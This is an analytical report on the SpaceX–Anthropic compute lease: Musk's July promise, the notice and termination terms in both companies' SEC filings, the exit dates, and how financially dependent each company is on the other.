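The table assumes an owner who calculates. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and thought the man was more likely to get it if his eyes were bloodshot. Similarly, an owner with a reputation for impulsiveness can make threats that would be empty coming from anyone else. Munster remarked that Musk can change his mind, which makes his promise less reliable but would also make a threat from him more frightening.

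### Where the four views part

The disagreement depends largely on facts about the lease and the two companies, including what the contracts allow. If SpaceX can end the lease quickly and without penalty, Anthropic depends on Musk's restraint. A long period in which SpaceX had no right to end the lease would protect Anthropic from a lawful cut-off, whatever Musk felt.

Another question is whether Anthropic or SpaceX needs the other more. The X user and Chkaiban could both be right. The X user is right about Musk's power if Anthropic could not replace SpaceX's machines in time, and Chkaiban is right about the restraint if SpaceX could not replace the rent Anthropic pays.

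Musk's argument depends on whether his companies have treated rivals that depend on them as well as he says, including when fairness put his companies at a disadvantage. The sceptics' case also depends on this history, specifically on whether his conduct, and not just his tone, has changed when his interests did.

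## What the contracts allow each side to do

When Musk made his promise on 9 July, SpaceX could not lawfully end Anthropic's access quickly. Neither company could give notice until about the start of August, and SpaceX would then have had to keep the service running for another 90 days. They have since changed the terms, and neither can now lawfully leave before the spring of 2027.

The companies signed "Cloud Services Agreements" on 3 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), although Musk calls the arrangement a lease. SpaceX owns and runs the machines and sells Anthropic access to them. In a dispute, a cloud provider can close a customer's account itself and leave the customer to sue afterwards, whereas a landlord generally needs a court order to remove a tenant from a building.

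### The terms of 20 May

SpaceX disclosed the monthly price of $1.25 billion, the end date of May 2029 and the 90-day notice period on 20 May in its S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic would pay less in May and June, while SpaceX was still bringing the capacity into service.

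The S-1 also included Colossus 2. SpaceX later put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 100,000 more than it had announced for Colossus 1.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the deal's value over three years, which Anthropic would pay in full only if neither side gave notice before 2029. Under the terms SpaceX first described, either side could have left after 90 days, so Anthropic's firm commitment was at most about $3.75 billion. The true figure would have been lower because the fee was reduced for the first two months, but SpaceX did not publish the reduced fee.

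### "A 180 day lease"

On 28 May, an X user suggested that the deal was for three years. Musk replied that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, although it might end up doing so. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX's Data Center* quotes him describing the deal as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that he had warned Anthropic that SpaceX might need the computers back if compute became "super tight". He also promised, "We won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp."

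Gizmodo thought this did not match the S-1, which seemed to fix the deal for three years. Investors had reason to care, since expected revenue was $45 billion if the deal ran for three years and a small fraction of that if it was short-term. On 1 June Musk repeated that the deal was short-term. Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that Musk said the deal might end or the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price.

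SpaceX changed its description the same day. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds a condition to the start of the sentence about notice, "After the initial three-month period". This largely reconciles the two accounts. If the three months began when the companies signed on 3 May, either side could first give notice on 3 August, and the service could end on 1 November. That is 182 days after signing, two more than Musk's 180. His figure was the shortest time the deal could last, while the S-1's date of May 2029 was when it would end if neither side ended it early.

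The new condition also doubled Anthropic's firm commitment, to about six months. Six months at the full rate costs $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline sum.

Musk's wording doesn't quite fit this account. Taken literally, "thereafter" puts the 90 days' notice after the 180 days, for nine months in all. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* read it that way, as a 180-day base term followed by a right to cancel on 90 days' notice. The amendment is better evidence because SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for what it writes in a registration statement. If the contracts had contained a six-month base term, SpaceX's lawyers, writing four days after Musk's post, would be unlikely to have put three months.

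It was still odd for Musk to reveal on X a minimum term that SpaceX had omitted from its S-1. The Information quotes Renée Jones, a law professor who once directed the SEC division that reviews such filings, as saying that companies and their lawyers are usually cautious before a share sale.

"Renewed" is also an imprecise word for what the amendment describes. The agreements continue until 2029 unless one side ends them, so they don't need to be renewed. But the supplier can leave on 90 days' notice, so it can ask for a higher price at any time and give notice if the customer refuses. Such a demand would be legal, unlike the threat to remove the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example. The customer has the same right and could use it to demand a lower price during a glut of computing power.

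In his May posts, Musk openly considered taking the computers back and promised only that he would give Anthropic time if he did. His July promise, six weeks later, never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly" probably meant much the same thing. This supports the strict reading, under which he could still end the deal gently. He has not said how long a reasonable off-ramp would be, or whether it would exceed the 90 days that SpaceX already owed under the contract.

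### The SEC's question about the unpublished agreements

All of these terms come from summaries. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX why it had not published the contracts themselves. "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement," they wrote, in a letter that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. They had noticed the monthly price, which SpaceX had added to its S-1 in response to an earlier staff comment.

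The SEC requires a company to attach its important contracts to its registration statement. The company may leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with four exceptions, one of which covers any contract on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX's lawyers replied in the 1 June letter quoted earlier that this exception did not apply.

The lawyers cited the ease of finding other uses for the machines and either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice, Cape Fear Advisors reports. They called that right "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement" and wrote that SpaceX had negotiated for it partly to stay flexible. This supports Musk's statement that the short term was SpaceX's idea.

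The argument about notice is weak on its own, because a company can depend heavily on insecure income, including income from a customer who can leave in three months. Cape Fear Advisors objected that the contract was worth about $15 billion a year to a company whose 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion. SpaceX's other reason, that it could easily rent the machines out again, is a better answer if true.

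The letter revealed one term that the S-1 had omitted, which was that either party could use its right to leave "without adverse contractual consequences". This presumably means there was no termination fee, so a lawful exit would have cost SpaceX only the rent under the contract. Anthropic would have had 90 days to find other computers and would have received no compensation.

The public could not have known this on 9 July, when Musk made his promise. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that the SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX on 13 July. But the three-month period and the right to give notice were already in the prospectus.

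### What SpaceX could do on 9 July

Musk made his promise 67 days after the companies signed, when the three-month period still had more than three weeks to run. Even if SpaceX had given notice on the first possible day, its contract would have required it to keep the machines on until about 1 November, 115 days after the promise.

This count assumes that the three months began at signing. SpaceX did not give a starting date, and the period may have begun when it delivered the first machines, which would make every date later, to Anthropic's advantage. The period probably did not begin as late as July, after the months of reduced fees, because the time spent bringing machines into service counts towards it. SpaceX's quarterly report of 4 August described its cloud agreements as having "an initial period inclusive of capacity ramp".

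The amendment can also be read as allowing either side to give notice during the three months, as long as the service continued until they were over. SpaceX could then have given notice on 9 July and switched the machines off on 7 October. Musk's 180 days are evidence against this reading, which would have let the deal end after only three months. In July Cape Fear Advisors also counted the 90 days from signing, ignoring the condition that SpaceX had added on 1 June. Its later article includes the three months.

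The difference matters little for the X user's claim, since SpaceX owed Anthropic at least 90 days either way. If Musk had shut Anthropic off immediately, "whenever he wanted," he would have breached the contracts unless an unpublished clause allowed it. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer who does not pay or who uses the service illegally. Musk also claims a right to reclaim the computers over harm to humanity.

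### The larger deal of October

Anthropic rented much more computing power from SpaceX over the summer and autumn. At the end of September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, by 龙, relays Reuters' report that Anthropic might pay SpaceX up to $84.5 billion by 2029, almost twice the sum known in May. Most of the larger sum was still cancellable on 90 days' notice.

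By the time Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, the maximum was $120.5 billion. In the passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic wrote that between May and October it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX.AI LLC, a SpaceX subsidiary. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, two and a half times the price in the June prospectus.

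Either side can still leave the two agreements on 90 days' written notice, but only after "initial non-cancelable periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027". Each agreement now has its own date. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November, and Cape Fear Advisors gives the same periods from the amended version.

The $120.5 billion is a limit on what Anthropic might spend, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out. It is more than the payments would total by the old end date of May 2029. The 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 come to $93 billion at $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic has not published what it pays for the seven months from May to November 2026, but they would add $8.75 billion at the June rate or $21.7 billion at the full new rate. The total is therefore between about $102 billion and $115 billion, at least $5.8 billion below the limit. Either the agreements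 now run past May 2029, or Anthropic has allowed for extra spending.

The firm commitment is again much smaller than the headline total of $120.5 billion. If both agreements lasted until the end of June 2027, slightly longer than the shortest possible term, Anthropic would pay $21.7 billion for the seven months from December. Apart from payments for the months before December, the rest of the total depends on both sides choosing to continue.

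Cape Fear Advisors found that the SpaceX deal is the only computing arrangement Anthropic names that either party can end on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the Reuters report carried by KSL, describes a decade of planned spending that rests largely on deals Anthropic cannot cancel.

### The exit calendar

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that either side could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Anthropic gave only the months in which the initial periods end. The calculated dates are right if each period ends on the first day of its month, but if the periods end on the last day, the exits come about 30 days later. The table shows the range.

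| Terms | First possible notice | Earliest lawful exit |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | At once | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX's amendment, 1 June | About 3 August 2026 | About 1 November 2026 |
| Musk's post of 28 May, taken literally | About 30 October 2026 | About 28 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October: earlier agreement | January 2027 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October: later agreement | March 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |

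As in July, the dates assume that neither side can give notice until the initial period ends. If either side can give notice earlier, SpaceX could already have done so on the earlier agreement, and that part of the service could stop in January. No such notice has become public.

Under the usual reading of the contracts, Anthropic has at least 117 days as of early December before SpaceX could lawfully withdraw any of the machines, almost exactly as long as it had on 9 July. That time shortens daily until the initial periods end. From April at the latest, either side can leave either agreement at any time on 90 days' notice.

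Because the agreements have separate dates, SpaceX could also end the earlier one and keep the later one, which was not possible in the summer. It would take back part of the capacity while Anthropic kept paying for the rest. The companies have not published how the machines are divided between the two contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much this would hurt Anthropic. A partial exit would be fairly easy to reconcile with Musk's promise, which rules out only serious harm.

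Musk said in May that he wanted a short contract term because SpaceX might need the computers. By October SpaceX had given up its right to take them back for several more months. That is a stronger assurance than anything in his July post, because Anthropic could go to court over it. The extent to which it reflects goodwill is unclear, since Anthropic also agreed to pay far more and gave up its own right to leave for the same months. Neither company has said which asked for the longer periods.

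SpaceX has published almost nothing about the change. Cape Fear Advisors found that none of SpaceX's SEC filings since the June prospectus mentions Anthropic by name. In its August report, SpaceX describes the initial period of its cloud agreements as "generally, a number of months", which could describe either the old terms or the new ones. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected that SpaceX would have to report any important change to the deal within days, but SpaceX filed no such report after the monthly price more than doubled. This is consistent with SpaceX's position that the agreements are ordinary business, but it also means that if SpaceX gave notice next year, the public might first hear of it from Anthropic.

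### Remedies and service levels

How much the contracts protect each side depends on the remedy for a breach, which neither company's published summary gives. When one side ends a contract too early, American courts generally limit damages to the period before it could lawfully have ended. For a cut-off on 9 July, that would have been the 115 days to 1 November. Large commercial contracts also often exclude claims for lost profits. If these do, SpaceX might have had to pay the extra cost of replacement computers over those days, but nothing for customers who left Claude and never returned, which could easily have been Anthropic's larger loss.

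Anthropic could instead ask a judge to order SpaceX to restore the service. A shortage of computing power would help its case, because money would be poor compensation if no one else could supply the machines. But even an emergency order would probably come too late to prevent an outage.

SpaceX has disclosed more about its contract with Google, signed on 5 June, than about its agreements with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 GPUs to Google by 30 September. If SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could end the contract, or take fewer GPUs and pay proportionally less. SpaceX's summary of the Anthropic agreements contains no such deadline or remedy. Anthropic may well have negotiated these terms, particularly for the capacity it expects in December, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

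Neither company has published a service level, the share of time a provider guarantees its machines will work. Cloud providers usually compensate for failures with a discount on later bills. A discount would do little to help Anthropic if SpaceX deliberately neglected its machines, and if the contract guarantees no service level, even bad service might not be a breach.

SpaceX wrote in its amendment that the structure of the deal permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". The sentence comes shortly after the passage on the right to terminate, so it most likely means that SpaceX can give notice and then use the machines itself. But the wording does not rule out a right to move some machines to Grok while the agreements are still running, and only the full contracts would show whether SpaceX has that right. SpaceX also wrote that it had enough capacity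 for both its own models and its obligations to Anthropic.

### What SpaceX can see of Claude

Anthropic is running its most valuable property on a competitor's computers. According to SpaceX, Anthropic keeps ownership of, and intellectual property rights in, its content, models and related data. SpaceX would therefore have no right to copy Claude or to train Grok on Anthropic's customers' conversations. This statement does not cover what SpaceX's engineers are able to look at.

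To answer a question, a GPU needs the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the text of the question. Encryption can protect both while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But the chip ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can calculate, and someone who controls the machine and its basic software could in principle copy them then. Nvidia's H100 and later chips offer a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from accessing this data. SpaceX's summary doesn't indicate whether Anthropic uses it or which company controls the software on the machines.

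The operator of a data centre measures its electricity use and network traffic. From these, SpaceX could estimate how busy Claude is, at what hours, and how fast demand is growing, without accessing the data itself. The estimates would be useful to a competitor, and would help SpaceX judge how badly Anthropic needed the machines before asking for a higher price. Contracts of this size normally restrict what the host may do with such information, but no such clause has been published.

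A cut-off would not give SpaceX control of the models. Weights are files, and Anthropic presumably keeps copies with its other suppliers.

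## How much Anthropic depends on SpaceX

If SpaceX switched off its machines, Anthropic would still own Claude but would have far fewer chips to run it on. In July SpaceX supplied perhaps a third of Anthropic's computing capacity and received a little under half of what Anthropic spent on computing, a share that has since grown. The X user was therefore wrong that Anthropic depended on SpaceX "completely", though suddenly losing that much capacity would have done serious damage.

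### The other suppliers

Anthropic's largest long-term cloud contracts are with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains from the S-1 that each contract requires Anthropic to spend a minimum sum whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. The sum for SpaceX, by contrast, is only the most that Anthropic might spend.

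| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Until | What it supplies, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | 5 gigawatts with the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Nvidia chips, all due by December 2026 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of them by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | capacity on its Azure cloud |

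The gigawatt figures come from company announcements that VKTR and The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* listed in May. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October version of the S-1, and Anthropic raised it a week later, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Anthropic has also begun leasing chips and dedicated data centres through partners, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. A further $125 billion to $150 billion would pay for capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

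Computing power from the smaller suppliers is less certain. Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*. CoreWeave also rents chips to Anthropic, but neither company's SEC filings mention the deal. Nscale, which has a deal worth about $45 billion, has promised only to use its "best efforts" to find the financing. Lambda, another young cloud company, would lose $34.9 billion of its deal if it failed to secure a lease on its building.

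Anthropic puts its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, and SpaceX's ceiling equals 13% of that. This share understates how much Anthropic depends on SpaceX in the near term, because only $69.8 billion of the total falls due by September 2027, and much of the rest is for machines that nobody has installed yet. As of July, Amazon, Google and Broadcom had promised up to 10 gigawatts of power, more than thirty times what Colossus 1 draws, but almost none of the Google and Broadcom part could serve a customer before 2027.

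### SpaceX's share of what is running

Anthropic has not published how much computing capacity it has in service, so the best available measure of its dependence on SpaceX is the share of its spending that goes there. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion, or 51% of that amount, from a customer it calls only "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

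Anthropic's own accounts support the view that it is Customer B. The company spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute "under short-term commitments", almost exactly what Customer B paid, although it did not name the seller.

The other suppliers received the remaining $4.83 billion, an average of $1.61 billion a month over the quarter. When Musk made his promise, SpaceX was charging $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic was paying the other suppliers about $1.61 billion a month in July, SpaceX's share was 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 1.61), or 44%.

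SpaceX's share in December is harder to estimate. Anthropic should be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month by then. Its longer-term contracts require another $5.2 billion in the fourth quarter, or $1.73 billion a month, which would make SpaceX's share 64% of the combined total. That is probably too high, because Anthropic can spend more than the contracts require and because the $5.2 billion omits leases that had not begun and contracts signed after September. Cape Fear Advisors includes those in an estimate of $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. If Anthropic were already paying the monthly average of that estimate, $3.82 billion, SpaceX's share would be 45%.

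SpaceX accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's computing capacity than of its compute spending. Anthropic wrote in its amended S-1 that short-term compute "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. The last two columns of the table show what SpaceX's share of capacity would be if its machines cost 50% more than the others, or twice as much.

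| 2026 | SpaceX, per month | Others, per month | Share of spending | Share of capacity at 1.5 times the price | At twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | $1.25bn | $1.61bn | 44% | 34% | 28% |
| Third-quarter average | $1.68bn | $1.61bn | 51% | 41% | 34% |
| December, others at the contract minimum | $3.10bn | $1.73bn | 64% | 54% | 47% |
| December, others at the coming year's average | $3.10bn | $3.82bn | 45% | 35% | 29% |

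These figures are rough because one month's bill may cover machines that start running in another. Comparing power gives a partial check on them. If the 325,000 GPUs in the June deal use as much power per chip as Colossus 1, they would draw about 440 megawatts, less than half of what Amazon is due to add by the end of the year. But Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips do different amounts of work per megawatt, and Amazon may deliver late.

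Under any of these assumptions, Anthropic would keep at least close to half of its computing capacity if SpaceX stopped supplying it. But SpaceX was its largest supplier by spending in the third quarter, which the list of long-term commitments does not show.

### What the SpaceX machines do

Anthropic seems to have rented Colossus 1 mainly for inference, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains why the site suits inference better than training. Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they must repeatedly wait for each other to finish a step, so the slowest chips delay the rest. Answering a user's question takes only a small group of chips, and each group can work independently, so older chips don't hold up newer ones.

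The claim in that article's headline that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok" is too strong, because Musk wrote that SpaceXAI had moved its training from there to Colossus 2. Mixed chips make training inefficient, but they don't prevent it. Anthropic has expanded its rental to part of Colossus 2, according to Verdict, which cites a post by Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. That part has newer and more uniform chips and could be used to train models or to run them.

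Anthropic probably uses some of SpaceX's machines for research too. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year, roughly a quarter of its total bill of about $9 billion for compute and infrastructure. (The article also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than the total and so presumably includes other costs.) SpaceX's bill for the third quarter was twice what Anthropic had spent on serving customers in the first half. Unless the cost of serving customers jumped, Anthropic cannot have used all of those machines for that.

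If Anthropic lost SpaceX's capacity, it could move chips from research to serving customers, though this would delay its next model. It would probably not give up all of its research, since in the spring it was rationing customers' use while most of its computing budget went elsewhere.

If Anthropic lost access to SpaceX's machines, users would probably first notice a return to rationing. Within hours, Anthropic could undo the usage limit increases it announced with the lease. Users would reach their limits sooner and wait longer for answers, and Anthropic might remove its most demanding features or its largest models from cheaper plans.

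The limits might have to go lower than they were in April, because the business has grown so much. Anthropic's revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion, while its spending on compute from suppliers other than SpaceX rose 42%, from about $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion. More efficient software and a more expensive model explain some of that gap. Even so, without SpaceX, Anthropic would have had to serve far more demand in the third quarter with only moderately more capacity than it had when it was already short.

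### Why 90 days is not long

Chips and electric power are scarce, and the companies best able to supply them also need them. Anthropic disclosed in a draft of its S-1 that it had asked its large cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, according to *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). Forlini reports that in the published version, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX cited the same shortage in its June letter to the SEC.

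The risk Anthropic described to investors applies to all its large suppliers, since each is also a competitor. But SpaceX, unlike the others, can end its deal on 90 days' notice and has no known investment in Anthropic to protect. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up*. That gives Amazon a strong financial reason to find Anthropic spare machines in an emergency, even if that leaves less for other customers.

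Software is a smaller obstacle for Anthropic than for most companies. A model tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run well on Google's or Amazon's until engineers rewrite the low-level code that divides up the calculations and moves data through memory, and check that the model's answers are still as good. Anthropic has already done this for Claude. Its S-1 describes a software layer that assigns work to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips across its suppliers, and that took "years of significant investment to build". The layer lets Anthropic move work quickly to any machine it has, but in an emergency this helps only if some machines are idle or doing less urgent work.

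New sites take much longer than 90 days to build, and many open late. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of the planned pipeline is credible. Some of the builders are former bitcoin miners who have renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates. Anthropic must pay its large cloud suppliers on schedule, but it can be much less sure when new buildings will open.

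Financing is another difficulty for the smaller suppliers. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that some of them depend on outside financing to buy chips, and that promised capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if the financing failed. A week earlier, Musk had written that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with little revenue outside AI data centres, and he predicted mass failures among the newer cloud companies. He competes with those companies and profits if customers doubt them, but if he is even partly right, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer than it plans to.

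### What an emergency move would cost

The only published estimate of the cost of an emergency move is $3 billion to $5 billion, given by Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). It covers "redundant capacity" (paying for two sets of machines during the change), reconfiguring Anthropic's systems, and penalties for slower service. Rolfes did not show how he arrived at the figure or say how quickly the move would have to happen.

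He published it on 9 June, when the rent was $1.25 billion a month, so the estimate equals two and a half to four months' rent. The rent has since risen to 2.48 times that amount. If the cost of moving has risen in proportion, it is now between $7.4 billion and $12.4 billion. It may have risen more, because a larger block of replacement chips is harder to find.

Rolfes also had mixed views on how exposed Anthropic was. He raised his score for its independence in computing from 5 to 8 out of 10 because of the SpaceX deal, arguing that a fixed price is easier to analyse than a fluctuating one. Later in the same note he warned that investors might be valuing a company "whose primary infrastructure is controlled by a direct competitor". The warning seems better founded than the score, because a predictable price makes Anthropic's costs easier to forecast but doesn't stop the supplier from leaving.

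His list omits lost sales. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day, so turning away a quarter of its paid business for 30 days would cost it about $1.4 billion. Herrera and Kahn report that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from companies that pay by usage, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would lose that income as soon as it turned the work away. Individual subscribers would keep paying for a while, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to ration them first.

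Staying with SpaceX is also expensive. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. If the short-term compute cost 13% more than equivalent compute under long contracts, the extra cost would equal the operating loss.

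Anthropic accepted that price because it could not get enough capacity more cheaply in time. The price also gives the company good reason to leave SpaceX when it can, and it wrote in both versions of its S-1 that it intends to "backfill" short-term compute with cheaper, long-term capacity. It does not name SpaceX there, but Cape Fear Advisors reasonably assumes that Anthropic would replace the SpaceX machines first.

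### When SpaceX could leave, and when replacements arrive

SpaceX could withdraw some of the machines as early as the start of April 2027 and the rest as early as the end of May. Amazon's new capacity, nearly a gigawatt, should be running before then. The Google and Broadcom capacity starts in 2027, but the companies have not said which month or how much will be available at first. The additional TPU capacity arrives in 2028 at the earliest.

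Cape Fear Advisors concludes that SpaceX could leave before the replacements are ready. It bases this mainly on $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that are conditional or can be terminated, often because the supplier still lacks financing, a site or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, so those contracts will be of almost no use if SpaceX gives notice at the first opportunity.

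The conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic about the contracts without such conditions. Anthropic expects to pay $45.8 billion on them in the year to September 2027, an average of $3.8 billion a month, which is more than double the $1.7 billion minimum for late 2026. The increase of $2.1 billion a month equals about two-thirds of what Anthropic pays SpaceX, and it should buy more capacity per dollar than the SpaceX payments do. Anthropic could therefore have a good part of the replacement capacity by the summer of 2027, if the builders deliver on time.

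But Anthropic ordered that capacity so that it could grow. If its customers want twice as much computing by next summer, the new machines will already be in use and won't be free to replace SpaceX's. If SpaceX then gave notice and withdrew its machines, Anthropic could probably keep its existing service running, but would have to turn away new business or slow its research.

### How badly each kind of cut-off would hurt

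An immediate cut-off on 9 July would have hurt Anthropic badly. It would have lost around a third of its capacity without warning, most of it probably in use by customers, when it was already keeping Fable out of its standard subscriptions for lack of computing power. It probably would have survived, because it could have moved some of its remaining machines from research to serving customers, and its largest investors had data centres of their own and a great deal of money at stake in the company.

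A cut-off severe enough to shrink Anthropic's business could also delay the money that Google and Amazon have promised, just when Anthropic needed it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that this depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets and on conditions in its computing contracts. Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

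Notice given in the summer, as soon as the contract allowed, would also have hurt Anthropic badly, though less suddenly. The best evidence is that between July and October, when it had every reason to look elsewhere, Anthropic signed up for far more capacity from SpaceX, a competitor, at a high price. It is therefore very unlikely that it could have replaced its existing SpaceX capacity by November. Anthropic would have had time to warn customers, lower its limits gradually and stop selling what it could not deliver, but it would still have started the winter short of machines.

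An immediate cut-off today would probably be worse than one in July, since Anthropic has built a larger business on a larger block of SpaceX machines. A cut-off with notice is becoming less dangerous. If SpaceX gives notice at the first opportunity in 2027, Anthropic would most likely lose growth and some research time, and the damage would depend heavily on whether its other suppliers' buildings open on schedule. By 2028, when the minimum for the year on its existing long-term contracts alone rises to $44.4 billion, Anthropic could probably replace SpaceX at moderate cost.

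## How much SpaceX depends on Anthropic

Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer. It supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when SpaceX made its first profit as a listed company. Without that revenue, and with the same costs, SpaceX would have made an operating loss of about $2.2 billion. SpaceX could survive such a loss because its satellite business is profitable, but its AI division would lose two-thirds of its revenue.

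### SpaceX's finances before and after the lease

SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. SpaceX acquired xAI and the social network X only in February 2026, but its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) restated earlier years to include them, so the 2025 figure counts their revenue. The satellite business, mainly the internet service Starlink, brought in $11.4 billion and the rocket business $4.1 billion. The AI business brought in $3.2 billion, more than half of it from advertising on X.

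Anthropic's original rent was $15 billion a year, nearly equal to the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses combined, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The AI business needed the money because it had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, the last before the lease.

| 2026 | AI revenue | AI operating result | Anthropic's payments | Anthropic's share of all SpaceX revenue |
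|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $0.82bn | loss of about $2.5bn | none | 0% |
| April to June | $2.56bn | loss of $1.26bn | about $1.5bn | 19.5% |
| July to September | $7.56bn | first profit | about $5.0bn | 34.5% |

The last two columns treat "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts as Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's main source of income. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元* (杨) reports that only one other customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the third quarter. That customer supplied 16.6% and may be several government agencies counted together.

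SpaceX's total revenue that quarter was $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Operating income was $2.79 billion, after a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. Net income was $4.4 billion, so items outside SpaceX's ordinary operations added about $1.6 billion after tax. SpaceX had lost $1.05 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%*, 2026).

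*SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses* (Condon, 2026) attributes the profit to both the satellites and the leased computers. The satellite business alone earned $2.37 billion in operating income. But the change since the spring came mostly from AI, where revenue rose by $5.0 billion in one quarter. About $3.5 billion of that came from Anthropic's higher payments, and some of the rest came from Cursor, which SpaceX owned from mid-August.

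SpaceX's AI division brought in 52% of the company's third-quarter revenue, but that includes revenue from Grok, Cursor and X's advertising. Google did not start paying its full rent for computing power until October. Udinmwen therefore goes too far in reporting that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue is probably still rising. From December, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, twice what all of SpaceX earned in 2025. If SpaceX's other income stays at its third-quarter level and Google pays in full, monthly revenue will be about $7.2 billion, of which Anthropic will supply 43%. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that SpaceX was aiming for annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year. At $7.2 billion a month, it would reach about $86 billion, or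 $49 billion without Anthropic's payments.

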